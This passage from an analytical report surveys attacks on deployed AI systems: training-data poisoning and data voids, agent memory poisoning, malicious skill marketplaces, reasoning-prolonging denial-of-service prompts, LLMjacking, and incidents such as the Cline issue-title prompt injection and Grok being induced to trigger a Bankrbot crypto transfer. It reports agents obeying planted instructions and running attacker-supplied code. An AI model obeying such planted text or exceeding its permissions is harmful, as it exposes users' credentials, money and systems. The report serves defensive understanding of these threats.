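Two later tests found a much smaller effect. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe an audit that put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin propaganda even when the questions came from it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that 5% of 416 answers supported false claims and 8% cited a Pravda site.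 They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for not distinguishing answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

NewsGuard has since helped NPR produce more reassuring figures. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

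Chatbots repeat propaganda more often when propagandists are almost the only people writing about a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets did not cover. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70% of answers, counting answers that named the source and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, its answers ranged from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence.

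Almost all the Pravda citations in Alyukov and colleagues' study also came in response to narrow questions of this kind. They conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. But an attacker can create a gap by inventing an event that no reputable outlet will report, so both explanations often apply. Flooding the web with articles about a well-covered war seems to achieve little, but a false story about an obscure company or a small town might work much better because there may be no published correction.

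Attackers can also disguise the source of false material. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Demos warns of false material on credible-looking sites, which a list of banned domains would miss.

Many of these results reflect what chatbots find through web search, so they provide little evidence about training. The best evidence on training comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training collection matched state-coordinated media. They then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the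 government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents were concentrated at the end of training, and the same number scattered through a full training set might have far less effect.

### An agent's memory

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the details of a project. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on this memory, describes the process with two equations:

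M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

At the start of session t, the system searches the memory left by earlier sessions, M_{t−1}, for entries relevant to the user's request, x_t, and puts the results, c_t, in the context window. When the session ends, the system updates the memory using the record of the session, τ_t, which includes any documents, messages and web pages the agent read.

Suppose a stranger emails an employee to say that a supplier has changed its bank account. The employee's AI assistant summarises the email, and the system saves the new account number to memory. A month later, the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the assistant retrieves the false number and treats it as fact. A filter that checks incoming messages can't detect the false number at that point, because the email is no longer in the context window.

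Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants stored the instruction or gave worse advice because of it.

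Laboratory success rates are hard to apply to real products. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack that reportedly planted its text over 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions. Some attacks assume that the attacker can already write to the memory or use the victim's account, which *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls impractical. A stranger would more plausibly plant text in material that the agent reads in its normal work. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that memory systems may then discard the planted text as unimportant or split it into separate entries that no longer work together.

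A false memory can last until someone notices and deletes it. It usually affects one user, or one team if several agents share a memory, but an attacker can reach more people by putting the same button on many websites. Instructions that copy themselves from one agent's files to another's could spread the attack further.

### Skills and other add-ons

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent uses to perform a task. The agent typically runs skills with all the user's privileges. Developers share skills through public marketplaces, many of which accept submissions from almost anyone.

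Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two large registries in January 2026. Automated checks marked 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched what it did. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of those collected. One looked like a calculator but gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and another secretly copied the user's outgoing email to an attacker.

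The true number is higher. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 413 suspicious skills that had not shown malicious behaviour and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among the rest. Most of the others in the sample contained code that stayed dormant during the one-minute test.

A few attackers produce most malicious skills. One was responsible for 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The ClawHavoc campaign spread malicious skills through ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent system. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys that customers use to access AI models. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated the download counts and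 ratings of their own. To publish a skill, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

Most of the malware was conventional. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds that 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an apparently harmless task. The novelty is that an agent may follow those instructions by itself. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the malicious or dangerous features in the written instructions, which a scanner that checks only program code would miss.

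The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of how many people have installed one, because attackers republish the same skill under new names. They also falsify download figures, which makes it hard to tell how many people installed each skill. A skill that isn't malicious can also be dangerous if it has more authority than it needs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study of 473 popular skills in which most could carry out a malicious action under some configuration.

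The marketplaces removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but any passwords already stolen remain useful to attackers until their owners change them. Attackers can also corrupt the ordinary software around a model, as they did with LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many models.

### Cost, persistence and reach

| Route | Cost to the attacker | How long the change lasts | Reach |
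|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Perhaps a few hundred documents, but a long and uncertain wait | Potentially the life of the model | Every product built on the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Access to a contractor, supplier or dataset | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | One product, or all of a developer's customers |
| Reference documents | A web page, or access to a company's files | Until someone removes the page or searches stop returning it | Assistants that search for that subject |
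| Memory | An email, web page or button that the agent will process | Until someone deletes the entry | Usually one user or team |
| Skills | One file and a new account | Until the user removes it, and longer for stolen passwords | Everyone who installs it |

Skills are the most practical route for a criminal today. They cost almost nothing, work immediately and can give the attacker full use of someone's computer. Pretraining data is much less convenient, because the attacker may wait months for a model to come out, cannot test the backdoor beforehand and may find that safety training has removed it.

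Average harm is a poor way to compare a backdoored model with a malicious skill. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of planting a working backdoor in a model that supports 50,000 products. On average, that compromises 50 products, the same number as a malicious skill that 50 companies are certain to install. But the skill can't affect more than those 50 companies, while the backdoor will usually affect nobody and occasionally compromise all 50,000 products at once.

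## How can attackers make a model unavailable or too costly to run?

An attacker may be able to stop a model from working without corrupting it, by giving it more work than its operator can handle or afford. Language models are especially vulnerable because the amount of computation a request takes varies so much. An ordinary website does roughly the same small amount of work each time someone opens a page, but a model may write ten words in reply to one question and ten thousand in reply to another of the same length.

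### Where the cost comes from

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as:

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_r + L_out)

L_in is the number of tokens the model reads, L_r is the number it generates while reasoning, and L_out is the number in its final answer. κ is the average computing time, memory and energy used per token. The sender controls L_in directly, but L_r depends on how the model responds, and for a hard problem it can be by far the largest of the three. The formula underestimates the resources used by very long responses, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones and so part of the work grows with the square of the length.

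Who pays for the extra tokens depends on how the victim gets access to the model. Subscribers usually pay a fixed monthly fee, so the provider bears the cost. Companies that build products on a model usually pay by the token, so they pay for the extra tokens themselves. Organisations that run a model on their own hardware lose computing time. Providers also cap how much each customer can use, so an attacker who exhausts a company's allowance can stop its product while the model keeps working for everyone else.

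### Traffic floods

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker uses many computers, often hijacked ones, to send a service more traffic than it can handle. The traffic may hit a login page or a network connection and never reach the model. Providers can filter much of it, as any large website does, but requests that look like genuine questions are harder to filter.

In November 2023, OpenAI attributed periodic outages to an abnormal traffic pattern that looked like a DDoS attack. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram. OpenAI's statement is evidence of an attack, but not of who carried it out.

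In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so a rush of genuine users probably added to the load. DeepSeek did not distinguish between attack traffic and user demand in its statement.

Attackers' boasts are weak evidence because everyone can see an outage and anyone can take credit for it.

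### Prompts that prolong reasoning or output

A model normally stops writing when it produces a special end token. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) examines prompts that delay or prevent this token, so the model writes far more than it should. Attackers can also cause this by poisoning training data. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), researchers who poisoned under 1% of a model's training data could make it write endlessly whenever a trigger appeared, and the backdoor remained after safety training.

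Long reasoning is harder to recognise as an attack, because hard problems also need it. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. Testing each puzzle on a real model would have made training very slow, since the best puzzles took over three minutes to answer. The researchers instead built a small program that takes about a fifth of a millisecond to predict the length of the response from the model's internal activity.

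In tests on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the puzzles averaged 60 tokens and drew responses averaging 17,096 tokens. Detectors that checked both the prompt and the start of the response caught fewer than 2% of the attacks. Problems from a 2024 school mathematics competition drew an average of 11,926 tokens from the same models, so an attacker can get much of the effect by copying hard problems from a textbook. A provider that blocked long reasoning would also turn away genuine customers.

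The team also simulated the effect on other users of a single server. When 10% of requests were hostile, they took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled 4.3 ordinary requests a minute instead of 8.5. If hostile requests are a fraction m of the total and each costs a times as much as an ordinary one, their share of computing time is:

share = m·a / (m·a + 1 − m)

The simulated result implies that a is about 16. At that ratio, hostile requests take half of the computing time once they make up about 6% of traffic. To reach that share at a provider that handles a billion requests a day, an attacker would need to send roughly 60 million hostile requests a day, which is a large operation. A company with one server and a few thousand requests a day is a much easier target.

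The simulation probably overstates the danger, because its ordinary requests were short factual questions and its server handled only one request at a time. Limiting responses to about 4,000 tokens reduced the hostile share to 27.4%, but such a low limit would also cut off legitimate answers to hard questions.

An attacker can also get other people to send the expensive requests. *OverThink* (2025) describes decoy problems hidden in public web content. A model that reads the content works on the decoy but still answers the user's question correctly, so the user may notice only a delay or a larger bill. The survey reports that general-purpose decoys increased reasoning by up to 46 times, and decoys tailored to the surrounding text by up to 7.8 times. One popular page could affect many products at once, and the attacker would pay for none of the computing.

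Large reported slowdowns can be misleading. The survey also reports that an attack called AutoDoS made responses more than 250 times slower. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested AutoDoS, its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and the responses were only about twice as long. A simple filter caught all of the prompts.

### Agents driven into loops

Limiting the length of each response offers less protection when an agent writes dozens of responses to complete one task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the tools that agents use. Each altered tool withheld the data the agent needed until the agent had called it repeatedly and written out a long, pointless list of numbers each time. The agent usually still completed its task.

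In the most extreme case, the attack raised the average output from 87 to 57,255 tokens, a 658-fold increase. Unrelated work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed. Safety monitors flagged less than 3% of the attacks because only the length of the exchanges was harmful. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost but did not reliably stop the attack.

Those experiments used a simulator. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar attack with a malicious skill in OpenClaw, a real agent system, and found a much smaller effect. The agents read 2.7 to 16.4 times as many tokens as for a normal request. Some wrote a short script to produce the list instead of typing it out. A real agent also reads thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before it does anything, so the same extra work multiplies the total by less. Most of the added cost came from rereading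 the growing conversation at every step.

False error messages can have a similar effect. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes an attack that intercepts an agent's request to a tool and replies that the request timed out and the agent should try again. The tool never receives the request, so the agent spends tokens on retries without making progress.

Dong and Lu's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be converted to dollars using the model's list price, which was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

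Normal request: 13,337 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 267 × $10/1,000,000 ≈ $0.019

Under the strongest attack: 218,697 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 1,273 × $10/1,000,000 ≈ $0.286

The attack adds about 27 cents to each request. A user who makes 20 such requests a day would lose about $5 a day, and 10,000 such users would lose about $53,000 a day. These are upper bounds, because about 90% of the input under attack was repeated text, for which providers usually charge less. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked request would cost about 6 cents, which is still 11 times the cost of a normal request with the same discount.

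### Stolen keys and exposed servers

Some attackers use a victim's model instead of disabling it, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". The attacker either steals a customer's access key for a commercial model or finds a server that its owner has left open to the internet. The victim gets the bill, and their products may stop working if the attacker uses up their allowance. The security company Sysdig estimates that, in the worst case, this could cost one victim about $46,000 a day.

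Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open models. These are potential targets, and the number of actual victims is unknown. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes a much smaller sample, in which researchers found 98 AI servers without login protection. Attackers had already compromised 45 of them.

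Criminals also sell stolen access. Techzine describes an operation in which one group scans for exposed models, a second checks that they work, and a marketplace resells access to more than 30 providers at a discount.

Gateways are especially valuable targets because a single break-in can affect all of a company's AI products. A gateway is software that holds the company's keys to several models and passes requests to them. Microsoft reports an intrusion through LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, in which attackers stole credentials and made money from the victim's computing power. In another case, attackers altered the program RAGFlow to capture new keys as the victim set them up, so replacing stolen keys would not help until the victim had removed the intruder. In June 2026, Darktrace observed cryptocurrency mining on a cloud server that appeared to run LiteLLM.

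Attackers find exposed servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 23% of them were searches for AI systems to exploit, and 175 in the final week were attempts to hijack the model.

### The October 2026 mining agent

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described a criminal agent that uses other people's models to plan its attacks. The agent's operators had sent their full instructions to a Symantec decoy that summer, apparently believing it was a real, unprotected model.

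*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that searches for exposed model servers, company gateways and connectors. When it finds a model, it sends a goal and about 74 tool descriptions. It instructs the model to scan for new targets, break into them, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions include a jailbreak that presents password theft as routine software development. A day later, a request from another address contained a script for installing mining software, apparently on servers that manage cameras.

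The hijacked model does the planning, while the mining runs on other victims' computers. The case is therefore both an attack on a deployed model, whose owner loses computing power, and a use of AI to attack others. If each step used 10,000 input tokens, 100,000 steps would cost the model's owner about $1,250 at the Gemini price above. Anonymity may matter more to the attackers than the money they save, because they are using somebody else's account and a provider can't stop them by closing one of their own.

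Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy did not run any of the agent's tools. The case is good evidence of what the operators intended, but it doesn't show how many models they hijacked or how many computers they infected. Zenity recorded an earlier attempt of this kind in March 2026, when someone connected a toolkit of more than 150 hacking tools to an exposed decoy model.

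### What outages reveal about dependence

Accidental outages are a useful guide to what a successful denial-of-service attack would do. The table lists three incidents from 2025 and 2026. The details for September 2026 come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and those for 2025 come from the companies' accounts and news coverage at the time.

| Date | Company | What stopped | How long | Cause the company gave |
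|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services | Many websites and apps, including the AI search service Perplexity | About 15 hours | A fault in the system that looks up internet addresses |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | Many websites, including ChatGPT and Claude | About 3 hours, with some effects for nearly 6 | An oversized configuration file |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, for some users | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors | A routing error (first period) |
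| 3 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude's website, coding tools and the service that other companies' products use | Part of the morning, until 9:16 Pacific time | An infrastructure issue |
| 3 September 2026 | SpaceXAI | Grok's apps and the service that other companies' products use | Up to about 3.5 hours | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |

All of these were accidents as far as anyone has shown. No company in the table attributed its outage to an attack.

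Outages at a single AI company are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints in the United States about ChatGPT alone. The number of complaints doesn't measure how many businesses had to stop work.

Someone using a chatbot could have switched to a rival's website, and Xinhua lists no failure at Google. A company whose product relied on one model could have switched only if it already had an account with another provider and had tested its product with that provider's model. Even a backup might not have helped, because a product that used Claude and fell back on ChatGPT could have lost both for part of the morning.

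Two providers can also depend on the same supplier. In November 2025, people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude encountered the same Cloudflare failure. After the September 2026 outage, SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis centre evidently supports other companies' systems as well as Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three failures that day were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency.

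It can be hard to tell an accident from an attack during an outage. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected that a huge DDoS attack had caused the November 2025 failure, then traced it to the configuration file.

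## Which attacks have happened, and how much harm did they do?

The best-documented attacks on AI products in use date from July 2025 onwards. The attackers used quite different methods, though news reports tend to call all of the incidents AI attacks. Some attackers deceived a model with planted text. Some broke into a computer by ordinary means and then gave instructions to the AI tool on it. Others stole credentials or altered software from an AI company, and could have done the same to any other company.

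### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. Amazon publishes the extension's code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One of the extension's build tools held a GitHub token, which works like a password, and the token had more permissions than necessary. An attacker used it to insert malicious code, which went out automatically in the next release, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

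The inserted code was written to start Amazon's command-line AI tool and give it a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, as described in JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from running. If it had run, the model would have received the prompt as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust emails and web pages does not protect against that, though the model might still have refused such a destructive request.

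The malicious code entered the project on 13 July and reached users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, researchers raised the alarm on 23 July, so the version was available for about six days. AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. Its bulletin does not give the number of people who installed the release.

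The first version of the AWS bulletin described an attempted change that had affected no end users. Two days later, AWS said the malicious code had been distributed with the extension but failed to run. The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", according to CyberInsider. It is unclear whether the syntax error was deliberate.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building large software projects, distributed through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 August 2025, its developers added to their GitHub project an automated job that mishandled the titles of changes proposed by outsiders. Attackers exploited this flaw with a crafted title and stole the token that Nx needed to publish on npm, according to BeyondMachines. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) also traces the theft to this job. This stage of the attack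 did not involve an AI model.

The attackers then published eight malicious versions. Anyone who installed one also ran a script that searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found on public GitHub pages. The script also looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and used any it found to help with the search (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", which means attacking a computer with trusted programs that are already on it. Coding agents are useful for this because they normally have permission to read the user's files.

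The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), or four hours, according to Plushcap's *S1ngularity*, which summarizes Nx's own account. BeyondMachines cites the security company Wiz's count of more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a blog post, gives 2,180 compromised accounts and 2,349 stolen credentials. The attackers later used stolen tokens to expose victims' private code, as McCarty (2025) describes in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

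A package's popularity is a poor guide to the number of victims. Gooding and colleagues put Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week, while McCarty gives more than 15 million for the affected packages. Even the lower figure implies about 137,000 downloads in an average five-hour period, more than 60 times the number of compromised accounts. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads, and many users were probably fetching older versions.

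It is also unclear how much the AI tools added, because the totals for stolen files and credentials do not separate what those tools found from what the rest of the script collected.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other services those businesses use, such as Salesforce's customer database, using OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password.

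An intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They do not explain how the intruder got the tokens. The intruder did not need to deceive the chat agent or even message it, because the connectors worked for anyone who held a token.

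Larsen and colleagues at Google think the intruder's main aim was to collect more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to cloud services. These credentials could give access to other systems long after Drift's own tokens had stopped working.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is the highest number reported for any of these seven cases, though some of the organisations may have lost nothing. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

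Salesloft first said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google found that the intruder had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The intruder's identity is uncertain. Field Effect reports that Google linked the thefts to a group probably based in China, but Google's own post identifies the intruder only by a tracking label, UNC6395.

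### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers began using a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. They allowed this agent to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that a stranger could have used it to steal the credentials for publishing Cline:

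1. The stranger posts a report with instructions in its title. The title goes straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude runs a program that the stranger supplies.
2. The program fills a store of files that the project's automated jobs share, until GitHub deletes the older files to make room.
3. The program puts altered files in their place.
4. The job that builds Cline's nightly test release loads the altered files, which send the publishing credentials to the stranger.

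Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the supplied program every time. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without success. Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the details on 9 February.

Cline also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, according to its own *Post-mortem* (2026). On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the token that Cline should have deleted to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool.

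That version was live for about eight hours. It was identical to the genuine one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent system. Cline says the attacker took no user data. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the number of affected machines in its title, but Cline's account contains no such figure.

The harm could have been far greater, because the flaw also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension. The company had recently announced that the extension had reached five million installations. Cline successfully replaced those credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

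SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline explains how the attack on its sorting agent could have worked but does not say that the thief used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" used the attack, while Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states this as fact.

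The evidence for prompt injection is fairly strong. Bargury recovered a deleted report from late January whose title contained planted instructions (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). The instructions closely resembled those in a public project where Khan had been testing the flaw. Khan had also noticed signs of tampering in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. Bargury concludes that the culprit was probably a bug hunter making a point, which would explain why the unauthorised version did so little harm.

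### LiteLLM, March 2026

Another package attack targeted the gateway LiteLLM. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building releases. This gave them a credential for publishing LiteLLM, and they uploaded malicious versions that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The versions were available for a matter of hours.

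LiteLLM was an attractive target because of the keys that gateways hold, but the attackers did not have to deceive a model. As with Nx, we cannot tell from download figures how many companies lost credentials.

### Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026

In this case the attacker needed to deceive only AI systems. Bankrbot is an agent that trades and transfers cryptocurrency when users instruct it to in public posts on X. It managed a wallet for Grok, the chatbot built into X. Someone got Grok to write a post containing a transfer instruction, and Bankrbot carried it out as if the wallet's owner had sent it.

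Grok wrote the text a user had asked for, and Bankrbot followed instructions from an account authorized to give them, so the attacker did not break into either system. Each system could look harmless when tested alone, which makes it hard to say which company was at fault. The transfer affected a single wallet, but of the seven it is the clearest real example of the "confused deputy" problem.

### Binance, October 2026

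The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance began in June 2026, when an engineer on the team responsible for the company's wallets downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned about the engineer's job and colleagues, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the company's findings, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

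In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fake company, held several interviews and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

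The attackers took about $6.3 billion. By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, which left roughly $3.5 billion missing. Most of the direct loss fell on one company, Binance, which promised to cover all customer losses. It said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

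The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies the accusation.

It is unclear what the AI tool did. The attackers may have tricked it into exceeding its permissions, or they may have given it instructions from the engineer's computer, much as the Nx script did. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element. He says none of the other steps required a model. Those steps were a tampered download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

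### The cases compared

| Case | Ordinary theft or intrusion | Deception of a model | Reach and duration | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Misused GitHub token and altered package | None, as the planted prompt never ran | Unknown number of users; about 6 days | None |
| Nx | Stolen npm token and altered packages | None at entry; the malware then gave orders to victims' AI tools | About 2,200 accounts by one count; 4 to 5 hours | Thousands of stolen credentials; exposed private code |
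| Salesloft Drift | Stolen OAuth tokens | None | Potentially over 700 organisations; 8 to 18 August | Stolen customer data and some email access |
| Cline | Stolen npm token and altered package | Probable, as a way to steal the token | Unknown number of users; about 8 hours | Unwanted but legitimate software |
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credential and altered package | None | Unknown number of companies; hours | Stolen credentials |
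| Grok and Bankrbot | None | Yes | One wallet; one transfer | Lost cryptocurrency |
| Binance | Malware and stolen credentials | Unknown; the attackers used an internal AI tool | One company; 5 months of intrusion, nearly 4 hours of withdrawals | About $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion of it later frozen or intercepted |

The durations measure different things. For the packages, they cover only the time when people could download the malicious version, and its users remained at risk for longer than that.

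### How common are attacks?

Seven prominent cases are weak evidence of how often people attack AI systems. One way to find out is to scan the web for planted instructions, as Google did with a large collection of crawled pages. Many of the instructions it found were jokes, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. The malicious ones were mostly crude.

A scan like this counts attempts but cannot show whether any agent obeyed them. It also covers only public pages, so it would miss instructions planted in a company's shared files or in an email, as with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found before any known attack.

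Security vendors can see some of this private traffic. Check Point and Zscaler, which sell protection against the attacks they report, both released new figures in 2026 based on data that their products collect from customers' systems. These counts are hard to turn into a rate for the whole economy because customers who buy AI security products may differ from those who do not, and an alert can come from a real attack, a security team's own test or a false alarm. The counts also include attacks that the model would have ignored anyway.

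Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, take a different approach and ask how elaborate the attacks have become. They use "promptware" for prompts designed to behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven possible stages:

1. Initial access: planted text enters the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to drop its restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for files and tools it can reach.
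4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker can send new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other systems or users.
7. Action on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data.

They applied this scheme to 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Incidents and studies | Four or more stages | Five stages |
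|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

(The paper's abstract gives 21 as the number of attacks with at least four stages over the whole period, although the figures in the table add up to 22.)

No attack went through more than five stages. Only two let the attacker keep sending new instructions through prompts alone. Once attackers could run code on a victim's computer, they usually switched to conventional malware, which suggests they had little need for a more elaborate prompt.

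The trend is weaker than it looks. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the latest period, but the samples are small enough that the difference could easily be chance. The definition of persistence is also so broad that it covers almost any attack through a stored document. EchoLeak, for example, counts as having a fourth stage because its email sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it.

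Most of the 36 were demonstrations by researchers, so the count mainly measures what researchers have shown to be possible. Researchers also have more reason than thieves to show as many stages as possible, because a thief will stop at the stage that gets the money.

The earliest financial loss in the collection, which Brodt and colleagues call a heist, was a $47,000 prize won in a public game in November 2024. Players paid for a chance to talk an AI agent called Freysa into releasing the money from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled.

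The collection is more useful for seeing what researchers think is worth attacking. Of the 21 most recent cases, 7 targeted coding assistants and 6 targeted workplace assistants. Real attackers also seem to think coding tools are worth attacking, since they targeted Amazon Q, Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, all of which are software that developers install.

### What public records miss

A successful prompt injection can leave little evidence. An employee whose assistant leaked a file may never notice, and the company may not have kept a record of what the model read. Even if the company works out what happened, it may have no duty to tell the public.

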